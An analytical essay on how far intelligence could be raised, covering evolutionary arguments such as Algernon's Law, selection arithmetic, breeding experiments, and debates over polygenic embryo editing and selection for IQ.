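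Engineers are freer than evolution to start again, and this has helped them improve computer chips. Fox warned in 2011 that transistors about 10 nanometers long would behave unpredictably, because a single stray boron atom could change how they worked. Chipmakers did face this problem, but they avoided much of it by changing the transistor's shape so that the critical part needed hardly any boron. Evolution could easily have got stuck at a local optimum before reaching such a design.

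The only limits that apply to everything that thinks, including present AI systems, are the speed of light and the energy needed to counteract heat. Both leave room for machines to far exceed the human brain, which runs on 20 watts and whose fastest signals travel at the speed of a racing car.

More computation is not the same as more intelligence, though. Most of the elephant's 257 billion neurons help it to move. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility must do about 35 times as much work to search one turn further ahead. Seventy million times as much computation would let it search only five turns further. A program that judges well which moves to ignore can search much further than that on an ordinary laptop.

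## 1996 to 2024: why have we not already evolved to be smarter?

Physics allows minds far more intelligent than human ones, so natural selection must have stopped at the human level for some other reason. That reason matters to anyone who hopes to raise intelligence with a drug, an operation or an edited gene, because if the change were as easy and useful as it looks, a mutation should have produced it long ago.

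### Algernon's law

In Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), surgeons turn a man with an IQ of 68 into a genius. They first tried the operation on a mouse, Algernon. The mouse declines and dies, and the man, now clever enough to understand what this means for him, loses everything he has gained.

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He argued that because the brain grew recently, most of the mechanisms behind human thought must be young in evolutionary terms and have had little time to become so entangled that changing one breaks the others. Simple mutations should therefore have been able to improve them, and the good ones should already have spread. If a simple change would bring a huge gain but has not spread, it must have a drawback that outweighs the gain.

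The page is dated November 1996, when Yudkowsky was 17, and he last revised it in February 1999. Much of it is a plan for producing geniuses by implanting stimulators in the emotional centers of children's brains. He later remembered coining the phrase at about fifteen, attributed it to a strange phase of his youth, and said he would now rather refer people to Bostrom.

*Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997), a mailing-list post, quotes a correspondent who noticed that the rule doesn't limit the size of an enhancement and implies only that the enhanced person's genes will do worse. Yudkowsky himself thought that people could get around the rule if they knew what they were doing, because they might not mind having fewer descendants.

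The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed the rule in 2010 and applied it to nootropics, the drugs people take in the hope of thinking better. The rule allows for changes that are complicated, small, or bad for fitness but still welcome. Gwern expects no other kind of change to work. In *Algernon's Law*, Gwern (2013) says that a healthy young person with an IQ in the 130s can do nothing to raise their underlying intelligence by 20 points. The claim is limited to underlying intelligence because practice can raise a test score without making anyone cleverer.

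In *Algernon's Law* (kiba, 2012), an earlier online discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that brain drugs fail simply because medicine is hard. Someone who tinkers with a complicated machine without the manual will usually damage it, whatever the machine's history. The objection is good because disappointing drugs fit both explanations equally well. We could tell the two apart only if scientists understood the brain thoroughly. Ignorance would then no longer be an obstacle, but if Yudkowsky was right, a simple drug with a large effect should still have a drawback.

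A more serious weakness is that chemists can easily make some changes that no mutation could. *the evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, gives iodine as a counterexample. Children who get too little of it before and after birth suffer lasting mental damage, and iodised salt prevents this for a few cents a year. No mutation could have done the same, because iodine is an element and the body cannot make it. Iodine does only repair a deficiency and does nothing for a healthy brain, as critics usually reply, but in many mountain regions the deficiency was the normal condition for as long as people had lived there.

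Arguments about Algernon's Law often go unresolved because people mean different things by it. *What is Algernon's Law?* explains that some treat it as a strict rule and others as a rough guide, and that some extend it from intelligence to every bodily improvement.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg turned the question into a test for proposed enhancements in their 2009 chapter, which they revised with van der Merwe in 2021. A proposal passes if there is a specific and believable explanation for why humans have not already evolved the proposed trait. Otherwise, the enhancement probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed yet.

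Bostrom and Sandberg recognise three kinds of answer. The first is altered trade-offs, where a change's drawbacks used to outweigh its benefits, but conditions are different now. The second is evolutionary incapacity, where the change would always have increased fitness, but selection could not reach it or lacked the time. The third is value discordance, where the change would never have increased fitness, but people want it for other reasons.

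None of these answers requires a human engineer to be better than evolution. A mechanic who could never design a car can still fit one with winter tires when it starts to snow. Even a poor mechanic who wants to collect rainwater can improve a BMW for that purpose by turning it into a container.

### What has become cheaper

Altered trade-offs are the easiest answer to apply to the brain, since food and safe births are now much easier to get. Suppose a treatment slightly prolonged the growth of an infant's brain. A longer childhood used to be dangerous, which would explain why evolution had not already made this change. Today nearly all children in rich countries survive, so the treatment passes the test.

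A drug that lets people sleep less is a harder case. If sleep only saved energy, cheap food would make much of it unnecessary. But sleep has other, poorly understood functions, which may still require as many hours as they did in the past. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise caution about stimulants such as modafinil.

The demands on the brain have changed as well. Accountants need to concentrate on spreadsheets for hours to catch errors, but a hunter-gatherer who concentrated that long on one small object would have risked missing a predator. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might now do better if less of the cortex were devoted to smell or to finding their way by landmarks, and more to handling symbols.

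These adjustments would be useful, but they probably wouldn't take anyone far above the human level. The first kind increases brain size, and the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests that a 10% larger brain would add only about four points. The second kind improves performance on one task but worsens it on another.

Yudkowsky, in *New report* (2013), draws a more hopeful conclusion from the fossil record. He takes the growth of the brain as evidence that each addition to it increased fitness more than the last, presumably because the wiring was improving too. If the returns had fallen steadily, growth should have stopped early. But growth would also have continued if extra brain tissue had become easier to feed, as cooking may have made it. We can tell from the skulls that bigger brains were worth having for a long time, but not whether the benefits rose or the extra tissue became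 easier to feed.

### What evolution could not reach

No process that builds with living cells can make certain things, such as diamond teeth. A titanium skeleton is also impossible, because although certain bacteria make microscopic metal crystals, they cannot join them together. Bostrom and colleagues call this fundamental inability, but they apply the term only when evolution also could not have gotten the same benefit another way.

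For intelligence, the condition is hard to meet. Evolution could not have made a silicon chip, but neurons can do many of the things a chip does. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers with a few thousand transistors, far fewer than the brain has neurons, so evolution had enough material for mental arithmetic, but the ability would not have led our ancestors to have more children. Only speed clearly meets the condition, since no rearrangement of neurons would carry signals at close to the speed of light.

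Local optima explain more. Suppose an improvement requires changes to three particular letters of DNA, and making only one or two of them does harm. A given letter changes about once in 100 million copyings, so all three change together about once in 10²⁴. About 117 billion people have been born, each with two copies of this DNA. The chance that even one of them started life with all three new changes is about one in four trillion. Harmful halfway stages can survive for a few generations, which improves the odds, but the combination remains unlikely to evolve, whereas an engineer who knew which letters to change could change all three at once.

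A single allele can also have both a good effect and a bad one. The ε4 version of the gene *APOE* raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the risk of childhood diarrhea, which used to kill many more people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a treatment could leave the allele active in early life and silence it later. Some equivalent might eventually evolve, but it would require further mutations.

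In other cases the rules of inheritance prevent the best outcome. If everybody in a population had exactly one sickle-cell allele, they would all have protection against malaria and none would have sickle-cell anaemia. But when two such people have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. If any alleles that affect intelligence work this way, inheritance keeps breaking up the best combination, however strongly selection favors it. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale.

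### How long a better allele takes

Even when every step is an improvement, selection may not have had time to finish. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, an allele that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to rise in frequency from 0.01% to 50%, which a short calculation can confirm.

Let *p* be the allele's share of all copies in the population, and let each copy raise fitness by *s*. For every copy that the ordinary version leaves in the next generation, the better version leaves 1 + *s*. The odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are therefore multiplied by 1 + *s* each generation, and their natural logarithm rises by almost exactly *s*. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and have to become even, so the time is

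ln(9,999) ÷ *s* = 9.21 ÷ 0.001 = 9,210 generations

This is the additive case, in which one copy helps half as much as two. The chapter describes the mutation as recessive, which must be a slip, because a recessive allele has no effect on people with only one copy. At a frequency of 0.01%, only one person in 100 million has two. The allele's share then grows by *sp*²(1 − *p*) per generation instead of *sp*(1 − *p*), and the time becomes

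(10,000 − 2 + 9.21) ÷ 0.001 ≈ 10 million generations

At 25 years a generation, 10 million generations is 250 million years, which is longer than mammals have existed. Long before then, the allele would have disappeared or reached a high frequency by chance.

Chance also removes most additive alleles. A new mutation begins as a single copy in one person, who may have no children or may not pass it on. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a beneficial mutation survives this stage with a probability of about twice its fitness advantage, so 499 out of 500 mutations with a 0.1% advantage disappear. Geneticists estimate that for much of the past million years our ancestors were equivalent to a breeding population of only about 10,000. With 20,000 copies of each stretch of DNA, a particular letter would mutate about once in 5,000 generations, and a mutation there with a 0.1% advantage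 would become established about once in 2.5 million generations, or some 60 million years. There must therefore be many small improvements to the brain that never became established in our ancestors.

Selection could have been fast enough to make people cleverer. Thousands of existing alleles affect intelligence, and selection can change the frequencies of all of them slightly at once, without new mutations. If the parents of each generation had averaged just 1 IQ point above their contemporaries, and the additive heritability had been 0.5, the average would have risen by half a point per generation. At that rate, a rise of 15 points would have taken 30 generations, or 750 years at 25 years each.

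Over about three million years, our ancestors' brains grew from roughly 450 to 1,350 milliliters. Over 120,000 generations, that is an average of 0.0075 milliliters per generation, about a seventh of a drop of water. This growth was fast compared with that of other animals' brains but extremely slow compared with what selection can do. For most of that time, either a slightly bigger brain must have brought few if any extra descendants on balance, or new harmful mutations kept undoing the gains. Lack of time therefore explains why we don't have the improvements that would have needed new mutations, but not why selection made so little use of the variation that already existed.

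### Wanting what selection did not favor

Value discordance easily explains why humans did not evolve a way to switch off their fertility at will. It only partly explains why they did not evolve greater intelligence, because intelligence helped people to survive and is also something they want. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where both are true, an enhancement that seems to have no drawbacks probably has a hidden one.

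People may still want much more of a trait than selection would ever favor. Imagine an additive allele that raised IQ by five points and reduced the number of descendants by 1%. By the same formula as before, it would fall from half of all copies to one in 10,000 in

9.21 ÷ 0.01 = 921 generations

or about 23,000 years. Many parents today would want it for their children, and an archaeologist who found that it had vanished would learn nothing about whether it worked.

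In a more speculative example from his 1996 page, Yudkowsky asked why people run out of willpower, when no law of physics requires mental energy to be conserved. His answer was that reasoning can lead people to goals that do nothing for their genes, such as going hungry for the sake of a principle. Boredom and exhaustion would then limit how long people pursue such goals. If he was right, a mind without those limits could spend decades on one problem. But tiredness may have a more ordinary purpose, such as giving brain cells time to recover, and in that case removing it would do damage.

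Of the three answers, value discordance most weakens the argument that evolution has already tried everything. Natural selection rarely acted on mathematical ability, so the absence of a species with an innate gift for mathematics is weak evidence that one could not exist.

### Too much focus

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made a careful case for pessimism, which reached a wider public through Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*. They accept that the mind is imperfect but object to the assumption that if some attention or memory is good, more must be better.

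Take the decision when to give up on one task and turn to another. Let *F*(*t*) be what a person gets out of a task in *t* seconds, and let *T* be the time lost in switching. The average return per second is

*F*(*t*) ÷ (*t* + *T*)

Hills and Hertwig give an example in which *F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*), so most of the benefit comes early, and *T* is 5 seconds. Someone who gives up after 1 second gets a benefit of 0.075 per second, and someone who persists for 10 seconds gets 0.067. The best time to stop is after 2.9 seconds, which gives 0.104 per second. A graph of performance against persistence looks like an upside-down U.

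A drug that makes people persist should therefore help those who give up too soon and harm those who already stop at the right moment. Some experiments fit this. In one, modafinil helped volunteers with lower IQs but not those with higher ones. In another, amphetamine helped weak performers on a word-association puzzle and made strong performers worse. The modafinil result could also occur if the test was too easy for the higher-IQ volunteers to improve on, but an easy test couldn't explain why amphetamine made strong performers worse.

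Hills and Hertwig also collected cases in which a strength in one area came with a weakness in another. High doses of caffeine keep people alert but make their hands less steady. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, had trouble recognising faces because he remembered each change of expression as something new. They also cite the hypothesis that some inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews are a by-product of selection for intelligence, but it is contested, so it doesn't reliably support their case.

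If selection has already found the best balance between two abilities, the loss in one should outweigh any further gain in the other. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of a resource between two abilities, and performance at each is the square root of its share. An even split gives 7.1 for both. Moving 20 units from one to the other gives √70 = 8.4 and √30 = 5.5, a gain of 1.3 and a loss of 1.6. Hills and Hertwig concluded that a mind enhanced in every respect is possible but extremely unlikely.

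### From drugs to redesign

Their argument is strong against a pill meant to improve every ability, but much weaker against a new design, because the square-root example assumes a total of 100 units. A brain with 140 units could give 70 to each ability and score 8.4 at both. Stimulants mostly change how a brain uses the resources it already has, so researchers who test them will keep finding trade-offs whether or not a larger total is possible.

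The same goes for the upside-down U. Any mind with several tasks has to decide when to give up on a problem, and a machine can get this wrong just as a person can. But a machine that worked and switched tasks ten times faster would get ten times as much done at its best stopping point, so the curve would keep its shape while its peak rose tenfold.

Enlarging the total is hard in a living brain. Its parts evolved to work with each other as they are, and a fairly small disturbance of its chemistry can bring on psychosis. Someone who enlarged one region would probably have to adjust a dozen others, so we should expect large improvements to the human brain to need many coordinated changes, as Yudkowsky's rule also implies. Machines have trade-offs too, but their designers can add memory or processors and rebuild whatever no longer fits. Shereshevsky's trouble with faces is no reason to expect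 the same problem in a computer with a large memory.

### First across the threshold

Bostrom argued in 2014 that humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization, because they were the first to build one. This assumes that cities come soon after the ability to build them. The record seems to contradict that assumption. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, in several regions independently and within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This suggests that people were clever enough long before the climate allowed them to farm.

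The delay matters little. If human brains had kept growing at their average rate during those 290,000 years, they would have gained about 90 milliliters, which corresponds to two or three IQ points given the correlation between brain size and IQ. Intelligence could have risen faster for reasons other than size, but the argument does not depend on people having built cities as soon as they could.

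A subtler problem, which Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, is that observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however improbable its evolution was. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This does not undermine Bostrom's argument about the minimum, which takes a civilization's existence as given and concerns only how close its founders are likely to be to that minimum. But his argument does not show how much more intelligent the founders of a civilization could be.

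### Miles's two ceilings

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was puzzled that it had made people so much more intelligent than survival seemed to require. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), an article in Philosophy Now, James Miles tries to explain why human intelligence rose so high and why it then stopped rising.

Miles argues that group life first limits animal intelligence. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, and cheating is easier to contain in small groups. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred, which is too few for scholarship or an elaborate division of labor. Humans got past this limit through language, which the biologist John Maynard Smith counted as the last of eight major transitions in the history of life. Shared ideas could then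 unite thousands of strangers. But from that point, he argues, culture governed behavior and natural selection had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stopped rising. He infers that no species anywhere will ever evolve to be much cleverer than humans, and that aliens will have an average IQ of about 100.

The last claim is true by definition if the aliens norm the IQ test on themselves, because the average score of any norming sample is set at 100. It would be true even of a species that found quantum mechanics as easy as counting.

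Miles's main premise is also doubtful. Natural selection continues as long as heritable differences affect how many descendants people leave, and culture often creates such differences. Keeping cattle, for example, favored the alleles that let adults digest milk. Ancient DNA shows that selection continued long after farming began. Culture might have favored quick learners, or people who had large families and did not read, but either would be natural selection.

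Even if the premise were right, it would limit only what natural selection produces. Miles writes that humans are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally", but elsewhere he drops the qualification and says that much higher intellects cannot exist. His argument doesn't support the stronger claim, because it gives no reason involving neurons, energy or computation why a gene editor or an engineer couldn't produce such an intellect. He also takes the prospect of artificial general intelligence seriously enough to worry that it would lack compassion.

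His argument is more compatible with Bostrom's than their conclusions suggest. If selection for intelligence ended when language arrived, humans have stayed at roughly the level that language required, which is close to the minimum for a civilization. This would not show how much higher intelligence could go, just as a farmer who stops breeding his cows for milk once they give enough for his family does not learn how much milk a cow can give.

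## 2014 to 2026: how far existing genetic variation could be pushed

Farmers who breed cows for milk keep getting more of it, mostly by combining alleles already scattered through the herd. In 2014 Stephen Hsu argued that human intelligence would respond in the same way. He estimated in Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* that a person with the better version of every existing variant that affects intelligence, and no new mutations, would be about 100 SDs above average, which would be an IQ of more than 1,000 "if the scale were to continue to have meaning".

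### Where the 100 standard deviations come from

Suppose that *N* variants affect intelligence. Each has a better and a worse version, the two are equally common, and every better copy adds the same amount. People have two copies of each stretch of DNA, so the number of better copies in one person is like the number of heads in 2*N* coin tosses. It averages *N*, with an SD of √(2*N* × ½ × ½) = √(*N*/2). The best possible genotype has all 2*N*, which is *N* more than the average. Measured in SDs, that is

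*N* ÷ √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

With 10,000 variants, the average person has 10,000 better copies out of 20,000, the SD is 71 copies, and the best genotype lies 141 SDs above the mean. These SDs measure only the genetic part of intelligence. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, a genetic SD is √½ = 0.71 of an SD of IQ, so 141 genetic SDs equal 100 SDs of IQ, or 1,500 IQ points.

The distance is so large because random differences mostly cancel out. Tossing 20,000 coins almost always gives close to 10,000 heads, and the odds of getting all heads are about one in 10⁶⁰²⁰. The fact that no such person has ever lived is therefore no evidence that one is impossible.

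Hsu reached the same figure by a shortcut. He estimated that one SD corresponds to about √*N* = 100 extra favorable alleles and that about 10,000 are available, which makes 100 SDs. This calculation doesn't account for how common the alleles are. Hsu himself found signs that the worse version is usually the rarer one, and in another example in the same paper, the average person has the worse version at only 1,000 of 10,000 places. Having about 33 fewer of these worse versions raises a person by one SD, so someone with none would be 1,000 ÷ 33 ≈ 30 SDs above the mean, less than a third of Hsu's headline figure.

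If the better version has a frequency of *p*, the distance to the best genotype becomes

√(2*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

genetic SDs. When *p* is 0.9, most people already have most of the better versions and there is less left to gain. Unequal effects shrink the distance further, because a few strong variants cause much of the ordinary variation but make up a smaller part of the total that can be added. To allow for this, one multiplies by the average effect and divides by the square root of the average squared effect. For an exponential pattern, with many small effects and few large ones, that multiplies the distance by 0.71.

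| Assumptions | Genetic SDs | Ordinary SDs | Nominal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 variants, equal effects, *p* = 0.5 | 141 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 variants, equal effects, *p* = 0.9 | 47 | 33 | 600 |
| 10,000 variants, exponential effects, *p* = 0.9 | 33 | 24 | 450 |
| 1,000 variants, exponential effects, *p* = 0.9 | 11 | 7 | 210 |

The last row is only slightly above the 6.33 SDs expected of the highest-ranked person alive, so the number of variants matters a great deal. Hsu's estimate of 10,000 was shaky. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and inferred that a difference of one SD in ability corresponded to about 40 differences in relevant DNA. But the noise in this comparison was 50 to 100 differences, more than the signal.

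### Whether the effects keep adding up

All these figures assume that the effects are additive. Within the ordinary range, the evidence for this is fairly good. In the studies Hsu cites, the IQs of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.77, and those of ordinary siblings who grew up apart correlate at 0.38. Siblings share half as much of the DNA that varies, and they are half as similar. If intelligence depended on rare combinations of alleles, siblings would seldom share a whole combination and would resemble each other less than that. (People tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, which makes siblings more alike and could hide some of the shortfall.)

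Hsu also explains why interactions between alleles would be hard to detect. When the worse version of a variant has a frequency of 10%, 18% of people carry one copy and only 1% carry two. Two copies could have an effect quite different from twice that of one, and the statistics would hardly change. This is a good reason to use simple sums to predict differences between ordinary people. But it also weakens the case for extrapolating beyond them, because intelligence would look additive in a population whether or not the underlying biology was.

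Existing people provide some evidence for the extrapolation. If the better allele of each variant has a frequency of 90%, 81% of people have two copies of it at any given variant, and about two thirds have two copies at both variants in any given pair. Almost every pair of alleles in the best genotype would therefore already occur together in billions of people. The full combination of thousands is untested, and trouble would have to come from many small effects that together push something past its limit.

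### Chickens and maize

Animal and plant breeders have pushed many traits far outside their original range. The most familiar case is the broiler, a chicken raised for meat. Researchers kept a line of 1957 birds without further selection, so they can raise old and new types side by side. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* reports that at 42 days the 1957 type weighed 0.54 kilograms and a commercial bird of 2001 weighed 2.67. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that at 56 days a 1957 bird weighed 0.90 kilograms and a 2005 bird 4.20. This change took about 50 generations, at roughly one a year.

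If birds of the same line differ in weight by about 10%, the 1957 birds had an SD of 90 grams, and the gain of 3.3 kilograms comes to 37 SDs. The same gain could also be counted as 16 successive increases of 10%, or 16 SDs. Even for a trait as easy to measure as weight, the number of SDs depends on whether the gain is counted in grams or in percentages.

The birds' breast muscle grew from about 9% of body mass to nearly 18%, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, but their heart and lungs did not keep up. Some birds get too little oxygen and develop ascites, in which fluid collects in the belly. The review of cardiovascular health warns against concluding that fast growth always leads to heart failure. Fast growth also goes with poor reproduction, as *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* explains, and breeders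 have to restrict the parent birds' food.

Broilers may also be close to the limit of how fast selection can make them grow. Today's birds reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kilograms in 34 or 35 days. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that growth at the apparent biological maximum would shorten this by only another 1.2 days.

The longest experiment of this kind began in Illinois in 1896, with maize. Each year the researchers measured the oil or protein in the kernels and sowed seed from the most extreme ears, in both directions. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

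| | Starting population | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who put the difference in oil content between the high and low lines at 32 of the original SDs. But the two lines moved in opposite directions, so the high line's gain alone is a fairer comparison for a forecast about intelligence. That gain was about 15 of the 19 percentage points, or some 25 SDs.

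The low lines stopped responding to selection because one had almost no oil left and the other had presumably reached the least protein with which a seed can live, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*. The high lines were still responding after a century. The low lines also still had genetic variation that could raise oil and protein. When the researchers reversed the selection on some of them after 48 generations, oil and protein rose again quickly, as *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* describes.

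At least 50 stretches of DNA contributed to the difference in oil, and none accounted for more than 2% of it, so maize oil resembles intelligence in this respect. But *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* adds that new mutations may have contributed to the response to selection. If so, the experiment overstates what rearranging the alleles present in 1896 could achieve, and Hsu's claim is about rearranging existing alleles.

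### Is intelligence like body weight?

Breeding experiments show that a species' genes can produce individuals beyond the best now alive, but they are less useful for estimating how far intelligence could go. A chicken with more muscle weighs more even if it can barely walk, whereas having more of something in the brain raises intelligence only if the rest of the brain can use it. One participant in an online discussion of Hsu's idea gave basketball as an example. The effects of genes for height may add up perfectly, and a man of 2 meters has a great advantage over one of 1.7 meters, but a man of 2.6 meters can hardly play at all.

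Racehorses may be a better model than broilers, because speed depends on heart, lungs, bones and muscles working together. Breeders have spent three centuries selecting for speed, with a great deal of money at stake. Yet no horse beat Secretariat's 1973 Kentucky Derby record in the next 50 years. Thoroughbreds descend from few ancestors, so their breeders have less genetic variation to work with, but breeders of other horses would surely have noticed if one were 30 SDs faster.

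Some traits also meet a physiological limit, regardless of the supply of alleles. Wild hens lay about one egg a month by Hsu's account, and farm hens lay almost one a day. A hen takes about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't repeat that thirtyfold increase.

Breeders also had the advantage of testing every generation and discarding the failures. A hundred human generations would take 2,500 years. Anyone who wanted to make the same change in one step would have to rely on the predicted sum of the genetic variants' effects, without testing the generations in between.

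### The race car

The biologist PZ Myers (2016), in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, objected that genes do more than one thing. He compared choosing every allele for intelligence to a novice designing a car by choosing every part, even the seats and steering, for speed alone. The car would be fast, but nobody would want to drive it, and the person might be just as badly designed. Myers would rather spend the money on nutrition and schools, which are known to work.

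He weakened his case by mistaking Hsu's 10,000 variants for 10,000 genes, which would be half of all human genes. A variant is a single place where people's DNA differs, and there are about ten million common ones, so Hsu's 10,000 are about one in a thousand. But the analogy doesn't depend on that mistake, because changing all the variants could do harm if they affect the heart or the immune system as well as the brain.

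The psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the argument in Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016). Clever people are healthier than others, whereas they should be sicklier if intelligence came at the expense of everything else. Someone with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100, and one twin study attributed 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. People with high IQs also tend to be taller and fitter and to have less heart disease. More recent comparisons between siblings in Britain support his conclusion. The sibling with more of the alleles associated with high intelligence tends to report slightly better health and is less likely to have high blood pressure.

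Alexander considered several reasons why such good alleles had not spread to everybody. They may have required too many calories in the past or made people more vulnerable to infections, or the bad versions may be recent mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. In each case, a modern person would benefit from the better version. He added that a designed child with an IQ of 150 should have about as many harmful trade-offs as a child born with that IQ by luck, and that few parents would refuse such a child.

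Alexander was less sure about an IQ of 300. If ten genes protect the heart, each might have a version that gives up this protection for a little more intelligence. A person could carry one such version and still have nine genes protecting the heart, but carrying all ten would remove the protection entirely. He knew of no evidence that harms compound in this way, and mentioned the possibility only as a reason to hesitate.

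The worry deserves more weight than he gave it, because none of his evidence counts against it. Take an invented example in which a person *x* SDs above average in intelligence is

0.2*x* − 0.02*x*²

At an IQ of 130 the formula makes a person 0.32 SDs healthier than average, and at 150 it makes them 0.44 SDs healthier. Researchers who studied ordinary people would therefore find that intelligence and health go together, much as real studies do. But the benefit peaks at an IQ of 175 and disappears at 250, and at 300 the person is 0.89 SDs less healthy than average. Broilers are a real example of this pattern, because the side effects on their hearts and lungs mattered little until breeders had changed the birds a great deal. Alexander's reply to Myers therefore holds up to about the level of the cleverest people alive, but beyond that the race car comparison is still a fair warning.

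### Five hundred edits

In 2025, *How to Make Superbabies*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith, estimated that making 500 edits to an embryo, using the genetic data already available, would raise IQ by about 50 points. The post also estimated that, with data from a million people whose IQs were known, 300 edits could give a child a greater predisposition to genius than anybody has ever had. GeneSmith's company works on the editing technology.

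A statistician at a pharmaceutical company replied on the same forum. He accepted much of what the post said about disease, where a few edits can have a large effect, but not its figures for IQ. His simplest objection was that an allele can be correlated with high IQ without causing it. If people with a certain allele disliked old buildings, their children would swallow less lead paint and do better on tests. Editing the allele into an embryo whose parents lived in an old building would not raise the child's IQ.

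He also showed how little we can learn about extreme cases from ordinary data. Suppose that each of a set of alleles either adds 1 point to an IQ of 100 or multiplies it by 1.01. Five alleles give an IQ of 105 under the first rule and 105.1 under the second, a difference no study could detect. With 500 alleles, the results are 600 and about 14,500. Adding 1 point per allele could just as easily overestimate IQ. A third rule, under which the gains level off and *x* alleles add 100 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/100)) points, also fits everyone now alive, as the other two do. It gives an IQ of 104.9 for five alleles and 199 for 500.

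The gains might level off or even reverse. In the statistician's example, 100 different alleles each raise the level of some chemical in the brain that most people have too little of. The average person has 7 of these alleles, nobody has more than 15, and 15 would be ideal. A study would correctly find that each allele is beneficial, but an embryo with all 100 would have far too much of the chemical, with disastrous effects.

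The statistician's last objection was that GeneSmith's model corrected too little for chance in the measured effects. Anyone who picks the 500 alleles with the largest measured effects will pick many whose effects were overestimated by chance. If the true effects and the measurement errors vary by the same amount, the best guess for each allele is half its measured effect. The correction matters most when effects are tiny, and an average edit was worth only 0.1 points.

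GeneSmith's co-founder, who had built the model, replied that the statistician had misunderstood how it made the correction. The statistician conceded part of this but still thought the estimates were too high. GeneSmith reported that he and his co-founder had since found two mistakes in their own work, and that fixing them had raised the estimate for 500 edits from 50 points to about 85. He also cited the basketball player Shawn Bradley as evidence that additivity can hold far from the average. Bradley is about 7 SDs taller than the average man and has an extremely high number of alleles for tallness. This is weak evidence because Bradley is only one man, whom researchers chose for his height, and because growing tall requires less coordination than thinking does.

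The two sides were closer than the tone of the debate suggested. GeneSmith thought that nobody could validate IQs above 150 to 170 at most, and that even an IQ near 300 would require other changes to human nature. The co-founder doubted that effects would keep adding up beyond 6 SDs. The statistician guessed that a third of the alleles really caused higher IQ, which would cut a 50-point gain to fewer than 17 points. But he also expected that people could eventually change intelligence as much as breeders have changed the chicken, once they had edited some children and seen which changes worked. They disagreed mainly about how much anyone can know before then, and here the statistician was right, because we can't use a model that fits people with IQs between 70 and 130 to learn what happens at 185.

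### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already make a much smaller change. In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the embryos to the womb. A company can compute a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents can choose the highest. The expected gain is

(expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal curve) × (SD of the predictor among siblings)

The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 SDs above the average. If a predictor explains 10% of the variance in IQ, its scores have an SD of 15 × √0.10 = 4.7 points in the population. The embryos are siblings, and only half of the additive variance lies within families, so the SD among them is 4.7 ÷ √2 = 3.4 points. The expected gain is therefore 1.54 × 3.4 = 5.2 points.

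Early predictors were worse than that. *Embryo selection*, an analysis by Gwern, put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points with the best score of 2016, and at 9 points if scientists learned the effects of all common variants. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. They also found that in only about a quarter of 28 large families with grown children was the child with the best genetic score for height the tallest. Hsu's forecast in Nautilus of 15 points or more from ten embryos was far too hopeful, because even a perfect predictor would give only 11.5 points if the additive heritability is 0.5.

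Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, published *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* in The Infinitesimal after a company called Nucleus announced a genetic IQ score for adults. The best public score based on cognitive tests explained less than 3% of the variance in IQ, and a score built from data on schooling explained about 6%. Even part of that came from the family rather than the child's own DNA. Parents with certain alleles may pass them on and also give their children more books, which makes the alleles' direct effects look larger than they are. Gusev cited an estimate that the direct effects of common variants account for only 14% of the variance, a limit that more data could not raise. The scores also predict less well in other populations; one that explained 2.6% of the variance among British people, for example, explained 0.6% among Poles.

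A predictor for choosing between embryos has to work between siblings, because all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, with the same books. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) reports on a study of British twins in which the scores explained up to 18% of the differences in cognitive and educational outcomes. About half of the prediction came from differences between families. If that leaves 9%, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain just under 5 IQ points.

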